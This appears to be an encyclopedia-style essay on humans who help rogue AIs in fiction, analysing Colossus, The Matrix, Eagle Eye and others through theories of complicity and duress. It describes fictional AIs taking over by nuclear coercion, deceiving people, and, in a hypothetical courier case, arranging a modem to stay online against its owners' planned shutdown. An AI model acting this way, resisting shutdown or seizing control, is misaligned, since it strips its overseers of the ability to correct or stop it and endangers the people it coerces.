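# Human collaborators of rogue AI in fiction, from Colossus to Daemon

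## What counts as collaborating with a rogue AI, and the works that show it

Human collaborators of rogue AI are characters in novels, films and television series who do part of an uncontrolled machine's work. Some act under threat, for pay or because they have been deceived, and others come to believe that the machine should win. The type dates back at least to D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), in which an American defense computer takes control of the missiles and soon controls its designer too.

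A rogue AI is one that pursues an aim, whether its own or programmed, against the will of the people or institutions that should control it. It need not be conscious, or even very clever. The program in Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006) counts as rogue even though it only watches the news for certain events and then runs the next step that its dead author prepared.

### Why the machines need people

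A computer needs people to do physical work such as pouring concrete. In *Untold AI video*, Chris Noessel describes how the merged defense computers of the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) order humanity to build the housing for a stronger machine of their own design. Other machines in the genre need much less help, such as someone to open a locked door.

Legal limits also lead fictional AIs to rely on people. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), the AI Wintermute holds limited Swiss citizenship, but a family company owns its hardware and software, and a special police force watches for AIs that try to enlarge themselves. Wintermute would struggle to hire a crew under its own name, so it works through a human front. An AI may also have trouble getting people to trust it. Office workers would balk at a request from a program that they would accept from a manager, so the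 program in William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011) writes in other people's names. Money is less of a problem, because fictional machines tend to get it easily and then spend it on people who have the bodies and legal identities they lack.

Writers also have their own need for a human collaborator. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a Stat Significant newsletter article, describes the Entity, the AI villain of the recent *Mission: Impossible* films, as boring, with a master plan and little else. In the 2023 film, the Entity works through a human agent named Gabriel, who can be read as the screenwriters' solution to the problem of a faceless villain.

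Fictional AIs may also have come to rely less on force and more on persuasion. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) reports on a set of films from the 1970s to the 2010s, in 29 of which an AI endangers individuals or a whole society. In the earlier decades the danger came more from the machine's resilience or physical strength, and in the 2010s more from cunning, manipulation and networking. A manipulative AI needs people to manipulate, so the later films should have more room for collaborators. The trend is loose, though, since *Colossus* is an early work with a collaborator at its center.

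### The main works

| Work | Date | Machine | Collaborator | Means of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | Novel 1966, film 1970 | Colossus, a US defense computer joined to its Soviet counterpart | Charles Forbin, its designer, and the governments | Duress: the threat of nuclear strikes |
| *Neuromancer* | Novel 1984 | Wintermute, an AI that a company owns | Case, a hacker, and the rest of a hired crew | Pay, a medical cure and a hidden employer |
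| *The Matrix* | Film 1999 | The machines that run a simulated world | Cypher, a member of a rebel crew | The promise of a comfortable life |
| *Battlestar Galactica* | Miniseries 2003, series 2004–2009 | The Cylons, machines at war with humanity | Gaius Baltar, a scientist | Desire and deception, later threats |
| *Daemon* | Novel 2006 | The Daemon, a dead game designer's program | Brian Gragg and many other recruits | Gamified recruitment: tests, tasks and ranks taken from games |
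| *Avogadro Corp* | Novel 2011 | ELOPe, a program that rewrites e-mail | Employees and contractors | Forged authority: messages in a manager's name |
| *Person of Interest* | Series 2011–2016 | Samaritan, a surveillance AI | John Greer and a staff of operatives | Belief, pay and orders |
| *Ex Machina* | Film 2014 | Ava, a humanoid robot | Caleb, a programmer | Manipulation of his sympathy and attraction |

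It is hard to say how common such characters are, because surveys of AI films have classified the machines and paid little attention to the humans around them. Stat Significant trained a model to read more than 24,000 plot summaries and found AI characters in nearly 15 percent of this decade's mainstream films. About half of those characters are villains, a share that has held for seventy years. Multiplying the two figures puts an AI villain in roughly 7 percent of mainstream films. A person helps the villain in some of those films, but the figures do not show how many. They also leave out novels, and the model had to label each AI as friend or foe, which is hard to do for a character like Ava.

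More detailed classifications also lack a category for human collaborators. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, ran the synopses of 113 films through text-analysis software and obtained six classes, among them antagonist, support and rule. All six describe ways of depicting the artificial being. Noessel's survey *Untold AI* (2018) comes closer because it covers the lessons that a viewer might draw about AI from 120 films and series. He lists 35 and ranks them by frequency. "AI will seek to subjugate us" is third, "AI will deceive us" is fourth, and influence through control of money is 31st. The list does not include the lesson that people will serve a rogue AI, though the reverse, that evil people will use AI for their own ends, ranks second.

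### Collaborators, victims, tools and allies

A collaborator is a person whose acts advance a rogue AI's aims, whether or not the person knows or wants this. In ordinary speech the word has meant something close to "traitor" since the German occupation of Europe, but here it does not imply blame.

A person counts as a collaborator only if they acted. Most humans in *The Matrix* lie in pods while the machines draw power from their bodies. The machines depend on them, but they are victims because they do nothing to help. When an agent program takes over a passer-by's body inside the simulation, the passer-by is a tool, because they decide nothing. A character can be both victim and collaborator, as in *Ex Machina*, where Caleb helps Ava escape and she leaves him locked in the house.

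Whose aim the AI serves also matters. In *Alien* (1979), the ship's computer and an android sacrifice the crew because the company that owns them has ordered them to bring back the creature. Since both machines are obeying their owner, anyone who helped them would be the company's accomplice in an ordinary corporate crime. *Person of Interest* is harder to classify. Its heroes use a back door into a government anti-terrorism system to protect people from everyday crimes, and viewers can reasonably disagree about who has the right to control that system.

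### Complicity

Complicity is a blameworthy contribution to a wrong committed mainly by someone or something else. Lawyers have worked on the idea longest. Bazargan-Forward (2017) explains in *Complicity* that in Anglo-American law, an accomplice becomes liable for another person's crime by intentionally aiding or encouraging it, and does not commit a separate crime called complicity. The required state of mind has long been disputed. The American judge Learned Hand held in 1938 that the accomplice must want the crime to succeed, while others think it enough that he knows his act will help.

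In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz proposes a Complicity Principle, under which people who intentionally take part in a wrong that others do are accountable for it, "independently of the actual difference I make". They are accountable because of their participatory intention, meaning an individual's intention to do a part in something collective. An innocent example is buying the wine for a picnic to which a friend brings the cheese. The principle departs from the common-sense view that people are accountable only for harms to which they made a difference and only for events they could control. Peter Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* illustrates the problem with that view using Kutz's case of the firebombing of Dresden. About 1,000 aircraft took part, and just as many people would have died had 999 flown. Each of the 8,000 crewmen can truthfully say that he changed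 nothing, so on the common-sense view nobody is accountable for the deaths.

Kutz applies the principle to an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer is complicit through constant dealings with the company, despite any doubts about its ends. If a researcher protests that she only works in the lab, Kutz replies that nobody in her position could psychologically sustain that belief. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, doubts this, and she seems right, because some people rationalize so well that they feel no strain. She would instead ask whether a person can coherently describe a job as harmless, given the rules and aims of the institution that defines it.

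Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, object that Kutz conflates participating in a wrong with contributing to it. Participating means joining in, but people can also contribute from the outside, as a householder who gives money to a Boy Scout contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. They hold that complicity requires at least a contribution that is neither involuntary nor accidental, made by someone who knows that it contributes and that what it contributes to is wrong. Culpable ignorance can substitute for knowledge on either point. The helper need not want the wrong to happen. In their précis, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they add that people who carry out the wrong together are co-principals, which is worse than being complicit, and that involvement that could have no causal effect does not amount to complicity.

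The two accounts therefore hold different people accountable. Kutz holds the bomber crews accountable whatever their effect, but he cannot easily do the same for a detached outsider who knowingly sells the bombs. Lepora and Goodin can hold the seller accountable, but they require at least a potential causal contribution. In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (2013), Lawson tries to widen Kutz's principle so that knowing participation is enough for blame.

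All of these accounts concern human wrongdoers, and a rogue AI may not be the kind of thing that can be guilty. Lepora and Goodin conclude that each person's blame depends on the badness of the wrong and never on the guilt of the other party. They draw this from cases like one in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots. Jim has done the worse thing, yet Sam is more to blame, because Jim acted under duress. On this view, the humans who help a machine are equally to blame whether or not the machine can be guilty. Bazargan-Forward similarly argues that a man is liable on the same basis whether he asks a friend to kill his enemy, reckoning the chance of success at 60 percent, or builds a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time. Kutz's account is harder to apply to a rogue AI because it is unclear what it would mean to share a "we" with Colossus,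 although the human organization that grows up around the Daemon is a group of the familiar kind.

### Three questions and a courier

Lepora and Goodin turn their account into a formula for blame. Reagle's online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes it out:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

B is the badness of the main wrong. R is the helper's responsibility, which depends on how voluntary the act was and on whether the helper knew, or should have known, both that it contributed and that the plan was wrong. If any of these three conditions is missing, R is zero. C is the size of the contribution, which depends on how essential the act was, how close it was to the harm and whether anyone could have reversed it. S is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

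Everyone who helps with the same plan has the same B. Collaborators differ mainly in R and C, which depend on what the person knew, how freely they chose, and how much the act contributed. Shared purpose adds to the guilt of a helper who acts freely and knowingly, but it cannot make an ignorant or helpless one guilty.

In a hypothetical case, an AI learns that its owners plan to disconnect it, so it arranges for a courier to deliver a parcel to the building that houses its servers. The parcel contains a radio modem that will keep the AI online.

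| What the courier knows | How free the choice is | What the delivery adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with no reason to ask | Any | Any | Collaborator, not complicit |
| The client is an AI whose owners appear to approve | Free | Essential | Collaborator, not complicit |
| Nothing, after ignoring plain warning signs | Free | Essential | Complicit, less than a knowing courier |
| Everything | Free | Essential | Gravely complicit |
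| Everything, and hopes the AI wins | Free | Essential | Worse still, and close to a co-principal |
| Everything | Free | One of five identical parcels | Complicit to a lesser degree |
| Everything | Free | Nothing, since the box is empty | Not complicit for Lepora and Goodin; accountable for Kutz if the courier belongs to the group |
| Everything | The boss threatens dismissal | Essential | Complicit, with some mitigation |
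| Everything | The AI's agents hold the courier's child | Essential | Collaborator, excused |

Invented numbers can illustrate how the verdicts change. In this example, the escape has a badness of 10, responsibility (R) and contribution (C) each range from 0 to 1, and shared purpose is left out. The courier who knows everything, acts freely and carries the only modem scores 1 × 10 × 1, or 10. If the threat of dismissal lowers R to 0.8, the score is 8. If instead four spare parcels halve C, the score is 5. The kidnapping lowers R to 0, so the score is 0 however much the delivery mattered.

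Knowledge takes the most care to establish because it covers both who the client is and whether its cause is good. A courier may have heard that an AI is loose without knowing that this parcel is for it. Another may know exactly who the client is and believe its cause is good, which is roughly Caleb's position. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is honest, and triple pay in cash with an instruction to leave the phone at home should make anyone ask questions. Lepora and Goodin limit the duty to ask to what a person could have found out, so a courier deceived by a perfect forgery is not to blame.

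Pay does not make a choice unfree in the way a threat does. Unless they are desperate, a courier who needs the money is in much the same position as one who wants it. Manipulation, which exploits or bypasses a person's judgment, is harder to classify because it can both distort what someone believes and weaken their capacity to refuse, so it may bear on two of the questions at once.

Contribution is hardest to judge when the AI divides its work among many people. Bazargan-Forward imagines a villain who collects hundreds of small donations to hire a killer and receives far more than the killer costs. No single donation was necessary, yet it seems wrong to excuse every donor. An AI that posts a thousand small delivery jobs where a hundred would do raises the same problem. Kutz's principle solves it if the couriers see themselves as members of a group. If each is a stranger doing one job, Lepora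 and Goodin's idea of potential contribution works better. A fifth parcel matters because the other four might have gone astray, much as a back-up assassin matters even when the main one succeeds.

The hostage case still raises two difficulties, though it looks like the simplest in the table. First, Reagle's summary counts a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint as complicit but blameless, which fits poorly with the book's own requirement that the contribution be voluntary. If complicity means blameworthy contribution, the teller and the courier are collaborators but not complicit. Second, the harm could be much larger. If the courier delivered a part for a nuclear weapon instead of a modem, the danger to one child would no longer clearly excuse the delivery. Lepora and Goodin allow that contributing to a wrong can be the right choice on balance when refusing would bring about something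 worse, but they insist that the wrong still counts against it. People who help a machine that can threaten whole cities face that choice with every order it gives.

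## Coerced scientists and governments in Colossus

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, directed by Joseph Sargent, people repeatedly face that choice. Charles Forbin seals the computer Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains and puts it in charge of America's nuclear weapons. It soon detects its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link. Both governments agree, still under no threat, and the President hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The two computers quickly develop a language that no human can read.

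### How the coercion builds

The threats begin when the two leaders, afraid that the machines are trading military secrets, cut the link between them. Colossus demands that they restore it. In the blog Sci-Fi Film Fiesta's (2020) scene-by-scene retelling, the President replies, "You will obey your superiors." Colossus then fires a missile at a Siberian oil complex, and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. Faced with losing both targets, the leaders give in. Colossus shoots down the missile bound for Texas, but the other destroys the oil complex and a nearby town, killing the townspeople. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that the Soviets were trying to reconnect Guardian but ran out of time.

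Both governments then choose to lie to the public, although Colossus has not asked for secrecy. The President announces that a missile test went wrong and that Colossus safely destroyed the missile, when in fact the machine had helped to start the attack. The Soviets blame a meteorite for as many as 6,000 casualties.

Forbin flies to Rome for a secret meeting with Dr. Kuprin, who designed Guardian. Colossus demands to know where Forbin is, and his staff tell it. The machines order Forbin home and order Soviet agents to kill Kuprin, or a missile will hit Moscow. The agents shoot Kuprin before Forbin can speak to him, and Colossus later explains that Kuprin was redundant because Forbin was available, according to Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024).

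Colossus next puts Forbin under constant surveillance, with cameras in his office and home. Forbin bargains for some privacy by claiming that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress. TCM's *The Forbin Project* reproduces the dialogue, in which he asks for every night and settles for four nights a week. The two use the time to pass messages to the rest of the team.

Members of the team then try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program. Colossus detects the attempt and, by threatening retaliation, makes guards shoot the men responsible outside Forbin's window. The guards could refuse, but they cannot know how many people would die if they did. Colossus orders the bodies left in Forbin's view for 24 hours.

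In its final broadcast, Colossus extends its threat to everyone on Earth, saying it will kill those who disobey. As a demonstration, it detonates two warheads in their silos, killing thousands. It also plans a larger computer on Crete, whose 500,000 inhabitants must leave, and names Forbin to supervise the construction of its successors. When Colossus tells Forbin that he will one day love it, he answers "Never!", and the film ends without showing whether he will do the work.

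The AI researcher David Pynadath jokes in *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007) that Colossus could have managed all this with a single rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." The joke is fair, because Colossus wins by controlling the missiles and being willing to use them. Its superior intelligence matters mostly when people try to trick it.

### The argument from duress

Duress is a threat grave enough to excuse, or sometimes justify, an act that would otherwise be wrong. The argument that it clears a person of blame has four premises:

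1. The threat is credible.
2. The person has no better option, such as escape, delay or a trick.
3. The harm avoided is greater than the harm done.
4. The person is not at fault for being exposed to the threat.

Only a justification needs the third premise, because a justified act is the right thing to do in the circumstances. An excused act may still be wrong, but the person is not to blame because hardly anyone could have resisted. Someone who gives away a friend's hiding place under torture may do more harm than they avoid and still deserve an excuse.

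| Act | Credible threat? | No better option? | Greater harm avoided? | No prior fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders restore the link | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| The leaders invent cover stories | No threat | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Soviet agents kill Kuprin | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Guards shoot the programmers | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| The leaders aim missiles at other countries | Yes | Probably | Only if they can disarm them | Doubtful |
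| Forbin works for Colossus | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the task | Doubtful |

Kuprin's killers have the strongest case for having obeyed. Moscow had about seven million inhabitants in 1970. Even if the agents had thought the chance of a strike was only one in a thousand, sparing Kuprin would have led to 7,000 deaths on average. After the strike in Siberia, they had reason to think the chance was far higher. Nothing in the film suggests that they could have faked his death, and they had no part in building either machine.

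The comparison changes somewhat if it includes the future. Kuprin understood Guardian better than anyone, so killing him made the machines harder to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his help would have added one percentage point to the chance of defeating them, and that defeating them would have saved 100 million lives. His death then leads to a million more deaths on average. That is far more than 7,000 but far less than seven million, so the agents should have spared him if they thought the threat was almost certainly a bluff, and were right to shoot if they were sure it was real. What happened to the town in Siberia therefore bears on whether the shooting was justified, as well as on why the agents were afraid.

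The two leaders pass the test when they restore the link but not when they lie, because nobody threatened them into lying. Their hardest case comes later, when Colossus orders them to aim their missiles at countries it does not yet control. Obeying protects their own people but puts others under the same threat, and whether it prevents more harm than it causes depends on what the leaders do next. Obeying can also clearly cause more harm than it prevents, as when Gaius Baltar in *Battlestar Galactica* signs an execution order at gunpoint and saves only himself.

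Forbin's case depends on what Colossus orders him to do. Giving up his privacy harms only him. Building a stronger machine could make it impossible for humans to regain control, and Colossus can always threaten another city if he stops.

### Whether duress can excuse killing an innocent person

Lawyers disagree about whether Kuprin's killers would have any defense. The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a pattern for state laws. Its duress defense, section 2.09, excuses a person who gives in to unlawful force, or the threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation" could not have resisted. The threat may be against someone else. The encyclopedia article *Excuse* gives an ordinary example, a chiropractor who said he filed false medical claims because a gangster had threatened to kill him.

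Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, which covers duress, makes no exception for murder. Its commentary argues that it would be hypocritical for the law to demand firmness that judges could not promise to show themselves. The Hawaii State Legislature publishes a similar rationale with its own version of the defense, that the law should not condemn what most people would do in the same position. Most people would shoot one man to save Moscow, so a jury applying this test would almost certainly acquit the agents.

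English law would convict them. In the leading case, *R v Howe* (1987), the House of Lords held that duress is no defense to murder, either for the killer or for those who help. The facts of that case were much uglier. e-lawresources' *R v Howe & Bannister* describes how Murray, aged 35, directed three younger men in two killings. Howe and Bannister, aged 19 and 20, beat the first victim after Murray threatened them with the same treatment, and a third man strangled him. The next night, Howe and Bannister strangled a second victim on Murray's orders.

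Two of the judges gave reasons that apply differently to *Colossus*. Lord Hailsham argued that an innocent person's life is worth at least as much as one's own or a loved one's, so a man who kills to save himself cannot claim to have chosen the lesser evil. This argument works when one life is at stake on each side, but not when killing one man would save a city. Lord Mackay found it repugnant that the law should give anyone the right to choose which innocent person dies, however extreme the circumstances. His argument covers Kuprin, and would do so even if the whole planet were threatened.

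English courts have since allowed a killing in at least one hard case. In 2000 the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation would kill the weaker girl, because otherwise both would soon die. That reasoning would not help the agents much, because Kuprin was in Rome and would have survived the destruction of Moscow.

For a time the law also treated helpers more gently than killers. *Murder and the defence of duress* (Roach, 2016) explains that in *Lynch* (1975) the House of Lords allowed the defense to people who aided a murder under threat, but not to the murderer. Under that rule, an official who passed on the order to kill Kuprin might have gone free while the gunman went to prison. *Howe* removed the distinction, which seems right, since the official and the gunman both acted under the same threat to the city.

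Whether duress should excuse murder is still disputed. In 2006 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended allowing duress to excuse murder, but the government did not act on its report. The commission reopened the question in *Homicide law* (2025). It expects to publish a consultation paper on defenses in summer 2027, according to its project page, *Law of homicide*. In Australia, the committee behind the country's model criminal code also saw no principled reason to exclude murder from the defense, according to a guide from the Attorney-General's Department. Under that code the response to the threat must still be reasonable, so a person must sometimes suffer the harm instead of committing the crime.

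*Colossus* supports the reformers' case. A rule that treats someone who kills to save seven million people as a murderer requires conduct that almost nobody would manage and that many would think wrong. Judges could do little to soften the result, because murder in England carries a mandatory life sentence. The case for *Howe* is stronger when the killing saves only as many lives as it takes and the threat is easy to invent afterward.

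The courts have also not had to settle whether a threat from a computer like Colossus can amount to duress. Duress traditionally means a threat from another human being, while danger from any other source falls under necessity. It is also doubtful whether a computer's missiles count as "unlawful" force. Lord Hailsham thought the distinction between duress and necessity made no relevant difference, and he seems right, because the agents would be no freer to refuse if the threat to Moscow came from a general.

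### The prior-fault objection

The most obvious objection to Forbin's duress defense is that he made the threat possible. *Colossus*, an essay on the film, objects that the scientists who built the computer, and Forbin above all, escape punishment and blame. Under the New York State Senate's *Duress* statute, which closely follows the Model Penal Code, a person loses the defense by "intentionally or recklessly" getting into a situation where duress is probable.

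There is plenty of evidence against Forbin. He boasts to the press that no human being can touch Colossus, and later says his team spent 11,000 man-years making it impenetrable. Sci-fi Interfaces finds most of the plot believable, but not that engineers would leave themselves no way to unplug the machine. Pynadath suggests that a military program was bound to worry more about enemies than about its own computer. The novel gives some support to that worry, since Jack Fisher, a leading mathematician on the project, turns out to be a Soviet spy who could have told the Soviets about an off switch. Still, the danger of sabotage is a weak reason to leave out an off switch, because the team could have guarded one closely.

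Whether Forbin was reckless, meaning that he knew about a serious risk and took it anyway, depends on the version. In the film he denies that Colossus can think for itself and is surprised when it finds Guardian, so he looks negligent, which is less bad. In Jones's novel he has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, and the President dismisses them. Kirkus Reviews noted when the book appeared in America in 1967 that his "nightmarish apprehensions" come true. The novel's Forbin is wiser but harder to defend, because he finished the machine despite seeing the risk.

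The best reply is that building Colossus and obeying it are separate acts. A man who carelessly starts a fire is responsible for it, but he is still right to break down a neighbor's door to get people out. The people of Moscow and Texas did not design Colossus, and letting them die would punish them for someone else's mistake. Forbin may lose his claim to sympathy, and perhaps his excuse, because he built the machine, but refusing to obey it is still not the right choice when obedience would save more lives.

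This reply still leaves Forbin responsible for much, because he helped create the danger that killed the people of the Siberian town. RetroZap's *Colossus* notes that he blames himself for the deaths, so the film is less forgiving than the essay suggests. The objection also applies to the President, who gladly handed over the missiles, and to the Soviet leadership, which did the same with Guardian. It does not apply to the agents in Rome or the guards outside Forbin's window, who inherited a situation others had created.

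### Obedience as a cover for sabotage

The people who obey Colossus are also trying to destroy it. Forbin follows the daily schedule it sets for him, which includes helping to create its voice, and he plans its defeat with Markham on the nights they are alone together. He concludes that its power depends on the warheads, so the two governments begin a three-year program to replace the triggers with dummies during routine servicing.

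The order to aim the missiles at new countries then helps the resistance, because crews must service every warhead by hand to carry it out. This gives them an excuse to open each one and swap the trigger much sooner than planned, so the same work serves both to obey the order and to resist it. If the plan had worked, the leaders could have said they had only pretended to threaten the rest of the world.

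Colossus has noticed the sabotage, however, and lets the work continue so that it can make an example of the crews. Under the broad definition, the saboteurs are collaborators even here, because their resistance gives Colossus the public lesson it wants and adds to the terror they meant to end. They are not complicit, because they did not know Colossus was using them and had no reason to want it to.

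Their sabotage shows that they did not share the machine's purpose. Sharing it would have added to their blame for obeying, under Lepora and Goodin's formula. But the sabotage also put other people at risk. In the film the warheads kill thousands, and in the novel Colossus responds by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles, whose residents never agreed to take part. The leaders therefore have to justify their resistance as well, and their best defense is that a small chance of freeing everyone was worth a large risk to some.

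### From fear to loyalty

Colossus expects to rule by fear only at first. In the broadcast it promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease, and predicts that people will come to defend it out of "the most enduring trait in man: self-interest." If it is right, its helpers will slowly lose the excuse of duress and become complicit. A guard may be blameless for shooting a saboteur to save a city, but not for doing so to protect a comfortable life.

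Some people might support Colossus for better reasons than comfort. Sci-fi Interfaces sets out a utilitarian case: wars have killed somewhere between 150 million and a billion people, so a computer that counts lives might judge a million deaths justified if they ended war. The article also notes a weakness in this argument, since humans backed away from nuclear war without a dictator. Supporters would also be trusting Colossus to cure famine and disease on little evidence, because the film mostly reports its scientific brilliance secondhand.

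The film gives no clear sign that the prediction is coming true. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek mentions a boy in one of the crowds wearing a Colossus T-shirt, who may be a supporter or may just have bought it before the takeover. The novel ends with a hint that the prediction may come true, when Forbin's vow of "Never!" is followed by the book's last word, "Never?"

Jones's sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), is set five years later, when war and poverty have gone. A group called the Sect worships the computer as a god, and Hachette's *The Fall of Colossus* describes its members enforcing the machine's word and hunting for traitors. Another group, the Fellowship, secretly plots against the machine. The police behead people for opposing it, so it is hard to tell how much of the worship is sincere.

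Forbin belongs to neither group at first. He is now Director of Staff, despises the cult and has accepted the machine's rule. He doesn't love Colossus, but he no longer has to be threatened with nuclear war to work for it. He turns against it only after it sends Cleo, now his wife and a member of the Fellowship, to a center where it studies human emotion through brutal experiments. He is loyal only while the machine's rule suits him, so the self-interest that makes him support Colossus later leads him to bring it down.

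The resisters are not admirable either. Edward Blake, who leads the Fellowship, disables Colossus by feeding it a mathematical problem, then uses the machine's automated warships to threaten the world's capitals. His threat lends some support to Colossus's claim that people would suffer less under it than under other humans.

In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), two Martian beings demand half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of humanity. As before, Forbin agrees under duress while looking for a way out. Blake, the former rebel, proposes restarting the original Colossus to save humanity. Colossus first sides with the Martians because it judges that their plan serves humanity's long-term interest. Forbin dies destroying the Martians' machine with a fleet of old-style battleships, and Colossus then negotiates a gentler bargain. The prediction in the broadcast has partly come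 true, since Blake, Colossus's bitterest enemy, has turned to it freely and out of self-interest. But Jones needed an alien invasion to bring this about, so the plot is weak support for the idea that people would come round to a machine that held them hostage.

### Threats by telephone in Eagle Eye

*Eagle Eye* (2008), directed by D. J. Caruso, applies the same method to individuals. ARIIA, a Pentagon intelligence computer, decides that the President and most of the government are a danger to the country and plans to kill them. It has no missiles to bargain with, so it phones people and threatens something each of them cares about. Rachel Holloman, a single mother, must obey or ARIIA will derail the train carrying her young son to Washington. Jerry Shaw finds money in his bank account and weapons in his apartment that make him look like a terrorist, and a voice on the phone tells him to run.

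The threats are credible because ARIIA controls traffic lights, cranes and trains, and it brings down a power line to kill a man who walks away from his task. It has also taken away the better option most blackmail victims have, calling the police, because the FBI is chasing Jerry.

Rachel's position differs most from that of Kuprin's killers on the third premise. They know that they are killing one man to save a city, but she cannot compare the harms because she knows only what she will lose if she refuses, not what her errands are for. She and Jerry steal a case from an armored truck without knowing that they are helping to prepare a bombing. Their ignorance is a second excuse, in addition to duress, but it weakens as the orders become more obviously criminal.

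ARIIA needs Jerry because his dead twin brother, an Air Force officer, had locked the plan with his own face and voice. After Jerry releases the lock, the computer orders Rachel to shoot him so that he cannot restore it. She points the gun at him but cannot fire. Her choice between an innocent life and a loved one's is almost exactly Lord Hailsham's case. If she had fired, she would have had no defense under *Howe*, though an American jury using the Model Penal Code's test might well have excused her.

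## Betrayal for comfort and desire in The Matrix and Battlestar Galactica

In the Wachowskis' film *The Matrix* (1999), Cypher, a member of the rebel crew, offers his captain to the machines in exchange for a return to their simulated world. Nobody threatens him, but after nine years of fighting the machines from a cramped ship, he wants to go back.

### Cypher's bargain

Cypher is a traitor from the first scene. In the opening phone call, transcribed in Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*, his crewmate Trinity asks whether the line is clean, and he says it is. Police arrive almost immediately. An informant has already given Neo's name to the agents, programs that hunt rebels inside the simulation. Neo is the rebels' next recruit, and Filmsite identifies the informant as Cypher.

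Cypher makes his deal with Agent Smith over a steak dinner. Smith wants the access codes to the mainframe of Zion, the last free human city. Cypher doesn't have them, so he promises to deliver his captain, Morpheus, who knows them, as Shmoop's *The Matrix Scene 22 Summary* explains. In return, he wants his body put back in a pod and his mind back in the Matrix, where he would like to be rich and important, perhaps an actor. Inverse quotes his explanation that, after nine years, he has learned that "Ignorance is bliss."

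Cypher also asks to remember nothing. The film does not explain why, but he already enjoys a steak that he knows does not exist, so forgetting would do more to spare him the memory of the war and the friends he sold than to protect his pleasures. It also makes the deal strange, because he would not know if Smith cheated him and gave him a poor and obscure life.

Cypher's betrayal leads to the deaths of four of the crew. He leaves a live phone for the agents to trace, and police kill Mouse in the ambush that follows. Back on the ship, Cypher shoots the two brothers watching over the crew's unconscious bodies, killing Dozer and wounding Tank. He then kills Apoc and Switch by unplugging them, but Tank shoots him before he can do the same to Neo. Cypher is an accomplice to whatever the machines would have done to Zion, but he bears more direct responsibility for the three killings on the ship,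 which he carried out himself and which Smith had not asked for at dinner.

While Cypher unplugs his crewmates, he tells Trinity that Morpheus tricked them, and that no one would have taken the red pill to leave the simulation if Morpheus had told them the truth. He has a point, since recruits must choose before they can know what the real world is like, and they cannot change their minds. But his complaint is against Morpheus, and it doesn't justify killing Apoc and Switch, who took the same pill.

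Cypher is seriously to blame because he knows what he is doing, acts freely and makes a contribution that few others could make. He does not seem to care whether the machines win, so he deserves almost no extra blame for sharing their purpose. Neo rescues Morpheus before the agents get the codes, but Cypher's potential contribution still counts against him.

### How unusual his wish is

Cypher's choice resembles one that the philosopher Robert Nozick posed in 1974. Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great poem or being loved, while they forgot that they had plugged in. He expected most people to refuse, and philosophers have long used that refusal to argue against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If pleasure were all that mattered, they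 say, people should be glad to plug in.

Most people refuse when researchers put the question as Nozick did. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven versions each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. On these figures, Cypher is in a minority of about one in six.

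The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were mostly refusing to give up the life they had, so in 2010 he reversed the question. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a stranger at the door explains that your whole life has been a program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. When De Brigard told people that their real life was in a prison, only 3 of 24 chose it. That result shows little on its own, because almost anyone would avoid prison. But when he told people only that their real life was very different from the one they knew, 59 percent chose to stay in the machine.

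Weijers tried to remove the preference for the familiar entirely. He asked students to advise a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself most while he was there. This time 55 percent favored the machine. Removing distracting details from Nozick's scenario had raised support by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added another 12, and giving the stranger a past in the machine added 12 more.

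| Experiment | Question | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's version | Would you leave reality for the machine? | 16% |
| De Brigard, prison version | Would you stay in the machine if your real life were in prison? | 88% |
| De Brigard, unfamiliar version | Would you stay if your real life were very different from this one? | 59% |
| Weijers, stranger version | Should a man who has spent half his life in the machine go back? | 55% |

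Cypher is much closer to Boris than to Nozick's reader. He grew up in the Matrix, has tried both lives, and remembers the simulated one as better. Nozick also meant his question for people whose lives are roughly as pleasant as average, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* concedes that someone in chronic pain or depression could reasonably plug in. Cypher is cold, hunted and tired of eating the same slop every day, and many people in his place would probably want to return to the Matrix too.

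The experiments are limited evidence about him. Most of the samples were small groups of students. Basil Smith also objected in 2011 that De Brigard's participants stood to lose their friends and families by unplugging, so attachment to people, rather than indifference to reality, may explain why some stayed. In Smith's own version, which stressed having to start again from nothing, 71 percent chose to stay in the machine. De Brigard (2025) maintains his position in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adding risk aversion as another reason people refuse to plug in and pointing to users of the online world Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences.

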